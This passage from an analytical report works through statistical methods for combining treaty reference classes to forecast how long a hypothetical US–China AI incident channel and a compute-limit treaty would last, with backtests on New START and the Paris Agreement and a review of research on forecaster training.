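| 5 | 67% | 6.3% | 75% |
| 10 | 81% | 4.5% | 81% |
| 20 | 95% | 2.7% | 88% |

This sorting may partly explain why the American agreements Nyarko studied seemed to end at a higher rate in their early years. A mixture of fragile and durable agreements would show that pattern even if each agreement had a constant hazard.

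Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* used the same kind of update to forecast when AI would match people at virtually any cognitive task. Davidson used intuition to set initial weights for several forecasting rules, then updated the weights on the fact that nobody had built such an AI by the end of 2020. If one rule had given that outcome a 50% chance and another 25%, the update would double the first rule's weight relative to the second's.

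The update assumes that every year is an equally hard test of an agreement. Suppose instead that only crises end agreements, and that 90% of durable channels survive a crisis, compared with 40% of fragile ones. A channel that starts with a 50% chance of being durable rises to 69% after surviving one crisis, but stays at 50% after five quiet years. If there are no serious AI incidents before 2031, the channel's survival until then will be weaker evidence of durability than the table suggests.

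A mixture average also assumes that one of the classes is right. The LessWrong essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends averaging on this basis when a forecaster has several models and believes that one is roughly correct but can't tell which. A reader of *Model Combination and Adjustment* criticized standard Bayesian averaging for updating as though exactly one model were true. A 2011 study by Kristine Monteith and colleagues found that the method did better when it also considered combinations of models.

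The incident channel may well combine the equipment of a hotline with the politics of an understanding between leaders. The forecaster can allow for this by adding a hybrid class. With equal weights on annual hazards of 2%, 8.5% and 15%, ten-year survival is 48%. If the channel survives five years, the weights become 45%, 32% and 22%. Adding the hybrid class barely changes the forecast, but the weights move less quickly towards one extreme.

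### Averaging the log-odds

Many forecasters average log-odds instead. The odds of an event are p / (1 − p), so a probability of 80% is odds of 4 to 1, and the log-odds are the logarithm of that number. The forecaster averages the log-odds and converts the result back into a probability:

ln[P / (1 − P)] = Σ w × ln[p / (1 − p)]

Averaging the log-odds gives 51% again for the two kinds of channel, because 82% and 20% are almost equally far from 50%. The methods diverge when one probability is extreme. Converting Schmidt's exit rate to a two-party treaty gave a ten-year survival rate of 99.4%, which wasn't credible, while bilateral alliances gave 50%. Averaging these probabilities gives 75%, but averaging their log-odds gives 93%, so one bad estimate close to 100% can dominate the log-odds average.

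Averaging log-odds can also produce probabilities that don't add up to 100%. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives an example that is easy to adapt to treaties. Suppose that in ten years a treaty will be in force, replaced or abandoned. Three reference classes each give a different outcome a 50% chance and the other two 25% each. Averaging the log-odds gives each outcome about 32.5%, for a total of about 97%. Averaging the probabilities gives each outcome one third.

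The case for averaging log-odds is mainly empirical. In *My current best guess on how to aggregate forecasts*, Jaime Sevilla recommends it as a default because it beat the mean and the median of the probabilities in the two large evaluations that Sevilla knew of. A simulation by a reader of *Average probabilities, not log odds* suggests one possible reason. The simulated forecasters all watched the same process but stopped at different times, and those who had seen more tended to give more extreme forecasts. Averaging log-odds gave these better-informed forecasters more influence and did better.

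That reason doesn't apply to reference classes. A class can have an extreme rate because its agreements require little or have 190 members, and neither fact makes the class more informative about a US–China treaty. Sevilla also makes an exception for models with mutually exclusive assumptions and recommends averaging their probabilities. The assumptions "the channel is a hotline" and "the channel is a leaders' understanding" are fairly close to mutually exclusive.

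Sevilla warns that no current method of combining probabilities gives consistent answers when forecasters convert them to yearly ones. For the two kinds of channel, averaging the log-odds of ending in a given year implies 56% survival over ten years, while averaging the log-odds of ten-year survival gives 51%. Mixture averages avoid this conflict if the forecaster updates the weights each year. A simpler precaution is to combine the probabilities for the date in the question.

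### Multiplying the odds

An average always lies between the rates that go into it. This is a problem when an agreement belongs to two classes that tend to fail early for separate reasons. The compute limit would restrict two rivals and also regulate a fast-changing technology. If each feature shortens an agreement's life, an agreement with both should end sooner than an agreement with only one.

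Odds multiplication treats each class as separate evidence that shifts a common starting rate. The starting rate comes from a wider class that contains both. If O stands for odds and A and B are the two classes,

O(both) = O(wider) × [O(A) / O(wider)] × [O(B) / O(wider)]

Suppose 80% of all agreements last ten years, but only 60% of those in class A and 60% of those in class B (invented numbers). The odds of lasting ten years are 4 for all agreements and 1.5 for each class, so being in either class multiplies the odds by 0.375. For an agreement in both, the odds are 4 × 0.375 × 0.375 = 0.56, a probability of 36%.

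The philosopher John Pollock derived an equivalent formula. If r and s are the rates in the two classes and a is the rate in the wider one, the formula in Pollock, in *Joint Probabilities*, is

P = r × s × (1 − a) / [a × (1 − r − s) + r × s]

Pollock gives the example of a patient with two positive tests for a disease. If 10% of such patients have the disease and each positive test alone raises the chance to 40%, both together raise it to 80%. Averaging would give 40%, the same as one positive test alone.

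The answer depends heavily on the wider rate. In the next table, both narrow classes have a survival rate of 60% in every row.

| Survival in the wider class (invented) | Forecast for an agreement in both classes |
|---|---|
| 40% | 77% |
| 50% | 69% |
| 60% | 60% |
| 80% | 36% |
| 90% | 20% |

Whether a rate of 60% raises or lowers the forecast depends on how often agreements in general last. The forecaster therefore has to choose another, wider reference class as a starting point. Starting from the alliances' 50% gives a forecast of 69%, while starting from the American agreements' 88% gives 23%.

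### Why overlapping classes break the formula

The rates for two classes don't determine the rate for agreements that belong to both, which could be anything from 0% to 100%. *Probable Probabilities* (Pollock 2007) argues that the formula gives a best guess because nearly all the ways to draw two classes with these rates from a very large population give a combined rate close to the formula's. Pollock treats this estimate as a default that forecasters should drop when they have reason to think the classes are related.

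The formula is exact if the classes are independent both among agreements that lasted and among those that ended. Within each of these two groups, agreements in class A must be as likely as the others to be in class B. In a hypothetical set of 2,000 agreements, 1,600 lasted. Classes A and B each have 200 members, of which 120 lasted and 80 ended.

| Invented example | Lasted | Ended |
|---|---|---|
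| All agreements | 1,600 | 400 |
| Share in class A | 7.5% | 20% |
| Share in class B | 7.5% | 20% |
| In both, if independent | 1,600 × 0.075 × 0.075 = 9 | 400 × 0.20 × 0.20 = 16 |

Of the 25 agreements in both classes, nine (36%) lasted. But if A and B contain the same 200 agreements under two names, the rate for agreements in both is 60%, and the formula counts the same unfavorable evidence twice.

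Pollock's general version corrects for this. Let α be the share of lasting agreements in class A that also belong to class B, divided by the share of all lasting agreements that belong to B. Let β be the same ratio for agreements that ended. The corrected odds are the formula's odds multiplied by α/β. With complete overlap, α is 1/0.075 and β is 1/0.20, so the odds rise from 0.56 to 1.5, and the probability returns to 60%. However, estimating α and β requires data on agreements that belong to both classes, and a forecaster with enough of that data could directly use the share of those agreements that lasted.

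Two of the reference classes for the compute limit, the caps on rival great powers and the US–Russian security agreements, share two treaties. Multiplying their rates of 60% and 63%, with the American agreements' 88% as the wider rate, would give a forecast of 26%. It would be that low largely because the breakdown of one relationship is counted twice.

Even without overlap, the formula may be too pessimistic. It works best when the evidence is a symptom of the outcome, as with medical tests. Pollock notes that independence usually fails when the evidence consists of causes, and that the formula then overstates the chance of the outcome, such as the chance of death for someone who has been both shot and poisoned. Rivalry and fast technical change are causes. If each adds its own yearly risk, we multiply the survival chances instead of the odds. Each feature lowers the chance of survival from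 80% to 60%, a factor of 0.75, so the chance that an agreement with both will last is 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.75 = 45%.

Pollock tested the formula by giving 13 people five seconds to search each of 100 paragraphs for two words. For every pair of people, Pollock used the formula to predict how often a word was really absent when neither had seen it. On average, the measured rate was 99.5% of the predicted rate. This is good evidence that the formula works for people who search separately, but weak evidence that it works for treaties that share members and crises.

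### Adding up cases at a discount

The methods so far combine percentages and ignore how many cases lie behind them. Discounted pooling adds the case counts of several classes after shrinking the less similar ones. If n is the number of cases in a class, y is the number that lasted, and a is a discount between 0 and 1, then

survival rate = Σ a × y / Σ a × n

The discount, a, ranges from 0, which ignores the class, to 1, which counts every case in full. Medical statisticians use a version of this, called the power prior, to borrow data from earlier trials. They raise the probability of the old data to the power a before adding the new data, which for simple counts is the same as multiplying the old counts by a. A class of n cases then carries about as much information as a × n new cases, according to *From priors to performance* (Chen, Santos and colleagues, 2026).

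Regulators accept such borrowing in some cases. In 2022 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Rebyota, a treatment that prevents a gut infection from recurring, after a trial whose main analysis included data from an earlier trial of the same product. But the FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guidance, warns that when adult data are used to judge a drug for children, large adult trials would often overwhelm a small trial in children, whatever its results, unless the adult data are given less weight.

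Pooling can let a large class of routine agreements outweigh a few close precedents. If four of ten close precedents lasted, compared with 900 of 1,000 distant ones, the pooled rate would be about 90%.

| Discount on the distant class (invented example) | Cases it contributes | Pooled survival rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (counted in full) | 1,000 | 90% |
| 0.1 | 100 | 85% |
| 0.01 | 10 | 65% |
| 0 (ignored) | 0 | 40% |

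The pooled rate is still 85% when each distant case counts as a tenth of a close one, a discount that a forecaster might think very strict. Real data have the same problem. Even if each of Nyarko's 7,966 American agreements counted as a thousandth of a case, together they would outweigh the five peacetime caps on rivals and raise the pooled ten-year rate from 60% to about 77%.

Similarity weights for whole classes therefore shouldn't be reused as discounts on single cases. A safer method is to limit how many close cases a whole class can count for, then divide that limit by the class's size to get the discount. If the 1,000 distant agreements can count for at most five close ones, the discount is 0.005 and the pooled rate is 57%.

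Statisticians have no agreed way to set the discount. *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss* (2026) says that how much to borrow has been an open question since Joseph Ibrahim and Ming-Hui Chen introduced the power prior in 2000. Many trials use dynamic discounting, which borrows less when the new results conflict with the old ones. *Posterior Quantification of Borrowing from Multiple Historical Control Data* (2026) explains that when there are several sources, each can have its own discount. But dynamic discounting needs new results to compare with the old, and no AI agreement has yet reached its tenth year. Until some do, forecasters have to choose the discounts by judgement.

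Pooling also requires the same outcome to be measured in the same unit for every case, so a forecaster can't simply add up cases from the different treaty datasets. Because pooling treats all the cases as evidence about a single survival rate, it can make the result look far more precise than it is.

### Treating AI agreements as a new class

Partial pooling drops the assumption of a single rate. It is a statistical model in which each class has its own rate but all the rates come from a common distribution. A class with few cases borrows from the others, and a class with many mostly keeps its own rate. If σ is the spread of the true rates between classes and e is the standard error of one class's own estimate, both in log-odds, the class's own data get a weight of

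B = σ² / (σ² + e²)

and the average of all the classes gets the rest.

Five classes from earlier sections illustrate this: bilateral alliances (50% survival over ten years), peacetime caps on rivals (60%), US–Russian security agreements (63%), American agreements (88%) and export control groups (95%). In log-odds, their average corresponds to 76% and their standard deviation is about 1.2. The estimate for caps rests on only five cases and has a standard error of about 0.9, so B, the weight on that estimate, is about 0.65. This raises the estimated survival rate for caps from 60% to about 66%, closer to the average.

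The model can also treat AI agreements as a new class that has no results yet. Its rate is then a fresh draw from the distribution of existing ones. Chen and colleagues describe the equivalent for a planned trial, which statisticians can work out before any patient enrols. With these five classes, the 95% range for the new class's ten-year survival rate runs from 7% to 99%. (This rough calculation treats the five rates as exact and separate, which they aren't.)

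The range is wide partly because the classes differ a lot and partly because five classes are too few to measure how much they differ. Each class supplies only one number for estimating the spread, however many agreements it contains. The table shows how far the true spread could be from the measured one, assuming the log-odds follow a normal distribution.

| Number of classes | 95% range for the true spread, as a multiple of the measured one |
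|---|---|
| 4 | 0.57 to 3.7 |
| 6 | 0.62 to 2.5 |
| 20 | 0.76 to 1.5 |
| 50 | 0.84 to 1.2 |

With four to six classes, the result depends heavily on what the forecaster assumes, before looking at the data, about how much the rates differ between classes. Chen and colleagues say this assumption needs the most attention, because it largely determines how much each class's estimate draws on data from the others. The FDA adds that even a supposedly neutral assumption can have a large effect when the data contain little information. Splitting the five classes into 50 smaller ones wouldn't help much, because classes that share treaties and crises aren't separate evidence.

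The model also assumes that the classes are exchangeable, meaning that before seeing the rates, the forecaster has no reason to expect any class to do better or worse than another. That is doubtful for the compute limit, which would require far more of its members than most of Nyarko's agreements did. The FDA suggests handling similar cases by including the known difference in the model and treating only the remaining differences as exchangeable. But estimating the effect of an agreement's burden would use up much of the information in five classes.

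The wide range of possible rates makes little difference to a single yes-or-no forecast. Averaging over the whole distribution gives an AI agreement about a 70% chance of lasting ten years, while the plain average of the five rates is 71%. The range matters more for updating the forecast, because if the true rate could be almost anything, the first few AI agreements to last or fail should change the forecast a lot.

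### Why equal weights are hard to beat

Structured analogies did no better with similarity weights than with equal ones, and the much larger literature on economic and business forecasts has similar findings. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reviews more than 50 years of that literature and concludes that simple averages are hard to beat. In the M4 competition, which tested methods on many kinds of data, an equal-weight combination came third for yearly series. In a study of economic growth and unemployment forecasts, few weighting schemes outperformed the simple average.

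Economists call this the forecast combination puzzle, because the best possible weights can't do worse than equal ones. But forecasters have to estimate the best weights, and errors in the estimates can reduce accuracy more than the weighting improves it. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) credits this explanation to Jeremy Smith and Kenneth Wallis, and adds that it applies most strongly when the best weights are close to equal.

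Equal weights can give a more accurate combined forecast than estimated weights. Suppose two forecasts have independent errors with variances of 1 and 1.5. The best weights are 60% and 40%, which give the combined forecast an error variance of 0.600. Equal weights give 0.625, about 4% worse. If the forecaster has to estimate the weights and is typically off by 15 percentage points, the variance is about 0.656, which is worse than with equal weights. Estimated weights do better only if they are typically within 10 points of the best ones.

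*On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) discusses Graham Elliott's finding that the possible gain from better weights is often small. Sudden changes in the economy can also make weights based on past performance out of date. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) adds that two sets of weights must differ by a surprising amount before the difference in accuracy is meaningful.

Most of this research concerns forecasts that people repeat every month or year, so weights can be based on a track record. Reference classes for AI agreements have no track record, which strengthens the case for weighting them equally. Sevilla reports that the choice of weights matters more than the choice of averaging method, but the weights that worked in Sevilla's examples were based on how recent each forecast was and how well each forecaster had done before. There is no equivalent score for reference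 classes such as "peacetime caps" or "export control groups".

Equal weights still depend on judgement, because the forecaster chooses which classes to list. Leaving a class out gives it a weight of zero, and splitting one class into two doubles its influence. Listing both the caps and the US–Russian agreements counts the INF Treaty twice. Wang and colleagues make a similar point about forecasts in general, that combining them helps little when they all use much the same information. A forecaster who uses equal weights should first merge the classes that overlap heavily and drop any that are clearly irrelevant.

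### Which method fits which doubt

| The forecaster's situation | Method | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| One of several classes fits, but it isn't clear which | Mixture average | The agreement may be a hybrid |
| Several people have given their overall forecasts | Log-odds average | One extreme number can dominate |
| The agreement belongs to two classes that are separate evidence | Odds multiplication | Overlap counts the same evidence twice |
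| There are a few close precedents and many distant ones | Discounted pooling | The larger class can swamp the closer one |
| AI agreements may differ from every existing class | Partial pooling | Few classes leave the spread poorly known |

A mixture average fits the incident channel well because the two governments haven't said whether they will build a staffed line or keep a list of contacts. Once they say which, the forecaster can shift the weights.

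The compute limit is harder to forecast because it would belong to several classes at once. Multiplying their odds would overstate the risks they share, and pooling their cases would mix counts of different things. A mixture average is still the safest starting point, but it can't fall below the lowest survival rate among the classes. If rivalry and fast technical change each add a separate risk to a treaty, the average will be too high, and the forecaster should lower it or add a more pessimistic class.

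## What forecast results, and how much does it depend on the choices?

Weighting the reference classes equally gives the incident channel about a 56% chance of operating after ten years and the compute limit about a 68% chance of still being in force. Both figures are averages across the classes and still need adjusting for facts the classes don't cover.

### The inputs

The table lists every class, what it counts as lasting, and its equal weight for each running case.

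| Class | What counts as lasting | Cases | 5 years | 10 years | Weight, channel | Weight, compute limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superpower arms control | In force | 11 | 79% | 62% | – | 25% |
| Bilateral alliances | In force | 304 | 71% | 50% | – | 25% |
| Broad multilateral treaties | In force with all major parties | 6 | 82% | 67% | 20% | 25% |
| Export control groups | In operation | 5 | 98% | 95% | 20% | 25% |
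| American–Soviet crisis agreements | In force | 8 | 95% | 91% | 20% | – |
| US–Russian working groups | Still meeting | 3 | 20% (assumed) | 4% (assumed) | 20% | – |
| US–China commitments | Still operating | 4 | 50% | 25% (assumed) | 20% | – |

The first row merges two overlapping classes, the peacetime caps and the main US–Russian agreements, and uses the average of their rates. The broad multilateral class combines the four environmental treaties with the two universal weapons treaties.

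Two assumptions fill gaps in the record. The first is a constant hazard, meaning that an agreement still in force is equally likely to end in any year, and it links the five-year and ten-year rates. It probably makes the survival rates too low for two classes. Seven of the ten superpower treaties with a known ten-year outcome lasted that long, and several ended only after fifteen years or more. US–China channels often resume after a break, so 25% may be too low for a question about a single date.

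The second assumption concerns the US–Russian working groups. None of the three lasted five years, but a rate of 0% would be too confident. Adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure gives 1 in 5, or 20%.

### Three sets of weights

Someone who thinks rivalry decides how long an agreement lasts would favour superpower arms control, which for the channel means the crisis agreements and the working groups. Someone who sees AI as a global industry that needs common rules would favour the broad multilateral treaties. In both sets of weights, every other class gets 10% and the favoured class gets the rest, split equally if there are two.

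The next table also repeats the calculation with averaged log-odds, and then with compliance in place of survival.

| Calculation | Weights | Channel, 5 years | Channel, 10 years | Limit, 5 years | Limit, 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture average | Equal | 69% | 56% | 82% | 68% |
| | Superpower | 63% | 52% | 80% | 65% |
| | Multilateral | 75% | 62% | 82% | 67% |
| Log-odds average | Equal | 80% | 58% | 86% | 74% |
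| | Superpower | 75% | 49% | 82% | 67% |
| | Multilateral | 81% | 63% | 84% | 70% |
| Mixture average, compliance (partly assumed) | Equal | 34% | 28% | 45% | 38% |
| | Superpower | 32% | 26% | 40% | 32% |
| | Multilateral | 38% | 31% | 55% | 45% |

The compliance rows multiply each survival rate by the share of surviving agreements that the parties keep. For superpower arms control, that share is 5 in 11, taken from the limits on fast-changing weapons that were still in force after ten years. For the multilateral treaties, it is 3 in 4. Of the four that kept their major parties, three had no known serious breach by a major party in their first decade, while the Soviet Union falsified its whaling figures under the fourth. For alliances, the share is 50%, roughly how often allies have kept their promises in war. No usable rate exists for export controls or for the channel, so the 50% used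 for both is an assumption. For the channel, this assumes that half of all working channels would get an answer in a real emergency.

The compute limit seems more durable than the channel, but only because its forecast assumes ratification and leaves out cheating, while the channel's forecast requires the channel to be working.

### Which choice matters most

The next table changes one choice at a time for the compute limit at ten years, starting from the equal-weight forecast of 68%.

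| Change | New forecast |
|---|---|
| Favour superpower arms control | 65% |
| Use the direct count of 70% for superpower arms control | 70% |
| Add American agreements in general (88%) as a fifth class | 72% |
| Average the log-odds | 74% |
| Count multilateral treaties as lasting even if a major party left | 74% |
| Drop the export control groups | 60% |
| Measure compliance | 38% |
| Multiply the odds of superpower arms control and multilateral treaties | 31% |

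Multiplying the odds has the largest effect, but the result is hard to defend. It depends on using the American agreements that Nyarko studied as the wider class. Using alliances instead gives 77%. The two narrow classes also share a cause of failure, since a powerful member can decide that a limit no longer suits it.

Among the choices that informed people would defend, the choice of outcome affects the forecast most. Measuring compliance instead of survival lowers it by about 31 percentage points, whereas the three sets of weights differ by only four. The weights matter little here because the two favoured classes have almost the same rate. Two people who disagree about whether a compute treaty resembles the INF Treaty or the Montreal Protocol could therefore end up within a few points of each other. Including or excluding export control groups changes the forecast more.

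Weights matter more for the channel, because its classes give it anywhere from a 4% to a 95% chance of lasting ten years. A forecaster who gave 60% of the weight to the US–China record and 10% to each other class would put the chance of the channel lasting five years at 59%, and ten years at 41%. Learning whether the two governments are building a staffed line or keeping a list of contacts would therefore improve this forecast more than any refinement of the formula.

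### Adding the facts of the case

A fact about the new agreement should change the forecast only if the reference class doesn't already reflect it. The forecaster can check this by asking how common the fact was among its past cases.

*A fixed expiry date.* Suppose the compute limit had an eight-year term, and the two governments had a 60% chance of renewing it (both invented). The US–Russian agreements had seven endings in 153 agreement-years, a yearly hazard of 4.6%. But three of the seven were expiries (SALT I, START I and New START), so applying the full hazard and then the chance of non-renewal counts expiry twice. Without the expiries, the hazard is 4/153, or 2.6%. The chance that the treaty is in force at year ten is then

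0.974^8 × 0.60 × 0.974^2 = 46%

With the full hazard, the answer would be 38%. The eight-point difference comes entirely from double counting.

The United States will have a new president by January 2029, before the channel's five-year date. The 50% rate for the four US–China commitments in the class already includes this risk, because all four went through a change of president within five years, so the forecast doesn't need to be lowered for it.

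Forecasters can separately account for the new government's view of the agreement once they know it. The earlier AI talks show that a new government can drop a channel and later want it back. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) quotes a former official who urged the incoming Trump team to continue Biden's AI dialogue and found little interest. The same administration changed its mind in 2026, after Anthropic released Mythos, a powerful new model. The talks planned for that September were to be the first on AI between the two countries under Trump, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

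A government's politics are weak evidence of whether it will leave an agreement. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found that populism and nationalism don't consistently lead to withdrawals from international organisations. Countries were more likely to leave if their preferences had moved away from those of other members or if their power was declining. Threats to leave are also weak evidence. In 2018 Trump threatened to leave the Universal Postal Union, which coordinates international mail, but the United States stayed after winning lower costs.

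Samaa TV, a Pakistani broadcaster, reported that after Trump and Xi met in South Korea, their defence chiefs agreed to set up military channels again. That suggests the earlier channels weren't working well. This isn't a reason to lower the channel's forecast, because the US–China class already includes the military talks and their interruptions.

Two other facts do justify an adjustment. Every arrangement in the channel's classes had started operating, but the AI channel apparently hasn't. Assuming an 85% chance that it ever starts lowers all its forecasts by 15%. The compute limit's classes already include some risk that outsiders catch up, but AI developers can probably catch up faster than missile builders, so the forecast adds an assumed extra hazard of 2% a year.

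| Forecast | From the classes | Adjustment (assumed) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel, 5 years | 69% | × 0.85 | 59% |
| Channel, 10 years | 56% | × 0.85 | 48% |
| Compute limit, 5 years | 82% | × 0.98^5 | 74% |
| Compute limit, 10 years | 68% | × 0.98^10 | 56% |

### Would the method have worked for New START?

One way to test the method is to apply it to an older agreement, using only what forecasters could have known at the time. The United States and Russia signed New START in April 2010, and it entered into force in February 2011. The test is to forecast whether it would still be in force in December 2026, about 16 years later.

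By the end of 2010, the main US–Russian agreements had existed for a combined 107 years and three had ended, which implies 63% survival over 16 years. Two of the five peacetime caps had lasted that long. Averaging the two rates gives 52% for superpower arms control. On the same evidence, the rates for the other classes were 67% for multilateral treaties, 33% for alliances and 89% for export control groups. With the weights that favour superpower arms control,

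0.7 × 0.52 + 0.1 × (0.67 + 0.33 + 0.89) = 55%

New START expired in February 2026, so this forecast leaned slightly the wrong way.

Anyone who read the treaty in 2010 could have made a far better forecast. The treaty had a ten-year term and allowed one extension of up to five years, so it couldn't be in force in December 2026 unless the two governments amended it. A forecaster who knew this should have given the base rate almost no weight.

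A more useful question in 2010 would have been whether any treaty would still limit the two arsenals in 2026. Only the end of the ABM Treaty clearly counted against that, since governments had kept to SALT I while they negotiated and had just signed a replacement for START I. One ending in 107 years implies an 86% chance that a treaty would still limit them, a forecast that would have been badly wrong. Chatham House's *The US and Russia* notes that people had expected a follow-on treaty, as had happened before.

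The date of failure also depends on which outcome the forecaster scores. A forecaster scoring continued participation would have recorded a failure when Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, three years before the treaty expired.

### And for the Paris Agreement?

Governments adopted the Paris Agreement in December 2015, and it entered into force in November 2016, so by December 2026 it will have been in force for about ten years. In 2015, five broad multilateral treaties were old enough to count: the whaling convention, the Montreal Protocol, the Kyoto Protocol and the two universal weapons treaties. All five had stayed in force for ten years. Adding one imaginary case of each outcome, as for the working groups, gives a 6 in 7, or 86%, chance of staying in force that long. All but Kyoto had also kept all their major parties.

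The other classes had ten-year rates of 69% for superpower arms control, 50% for alliances and 94% for export control groups. With the weights that favour multilateral treaties, the method gives the following forecasts.

| Question for December 2026 | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Is New START in force? | 55% | No |
| Is the Paris Agreement in force? | 81% | Yes |
| Does the Paris Agreement still have all its major parties? | 77% | No, the United States left in January 2026 |

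The method did well on the Paris Agreement's formal survival and badly on its membership.

These two checks are very weak evidence for or against the method. Suppose someone starts out thinking it equally likely that the method's probabilities are right or that every such question is a coin toss. The method gave a 45% chance that New START would end and an 81% chance that the Paris Agreement would survive, which makes 36% for both, compared with 25% for two coin tosses. These results should raise confidence in the method only from 50% to 59%. If the second check is instead about the Paris Agreement's major parties, confidence should fall to 29%.

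Hindsight may also have influenced the choice of classes and weights, even though the rates use only old information. A better test would cover dozens of agreements picked at random from a list that existed at the time.

### Does training in comparison classes help?

Forecasting tournaments provide much more data, though on a different kind of question. From 2011 to 2015, a US intelligence research agency had thousands of volunteers estimate the probability of political and economic events. The organisers of the winning team randomly assigned some of their forecasters to a probability course that took less than an hour. Its first lesson was to find a comparison class, another name for a reference class.

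In 2016 Welton Chang and colleagues reported that trained forecasters' Brier scores were 6–12% better than those of untrained forecasters in all four years. In the final year, trained forecasters could tick a box to show which lessons they had used. Those who ticked "comparison classes" were more accurate than those who used none of the lessons.

In *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022) call the evidence on comparison classes "far from decisive", because people often misreport how they reached a judgement. They trained a program to detect comparison classes in forecasters' written explanations. Its scores had a correlation of only 0.29 with the forecasters' own reports, but predicted accuracy better than those reports did. The correlation between comparison-class use and accuracy was 0.32 in the original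 tournament and 0.18 in a later one. Careful people may both use comparison classes and forecast well, so these correlations don't show that using the classes caused the accuracy.

Random assignment can separate the two explanations, but the results conflict. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares 214 trained newcomers with 199 untrained ones from the original experiment. Training made people use more statistical reasoning, but the two groups' accuracy differed by only 0.01 standard deviations. With samples of this size, an average benefit much above 0.2 standard deviations is unlikely. Chang and colleagues found benefits of roughly 0.3 to 0.6 standard deviations.

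Differences between the samples may explain part of the gap. Chang and colleagues included returning forecasters and counted only people who had answered more than 30 questions, while the later comparison covered newcomers who had written explanations. Both therefore dropped some people after random assignment, which could have distorted either result.

*Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) found a clearer benefit from training in a separate experiment. People who took about 30 minutes of training beat a control group that had read popular articles about forecasting, by 0.56 standard deviations. But none of these experiments taught comparison classes alone, so the benefit could have come from other lessons, such as avoiding overconfidence.

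Short training probably helps forecasters somewhat, and comparison classes are a plausible reason, but this evidence is weaker support for using them to forecast treaties. The tournament questions ran from a few weeks to about a year, and those in the later tournament stayed open for 97 days on average. Forecasters could often use frequent events, such as North Korean missile launches, and learn from their mistakes within months. Someone forecasting the compute limit would have a handful of disputed precedents and would wait ten years for the result.
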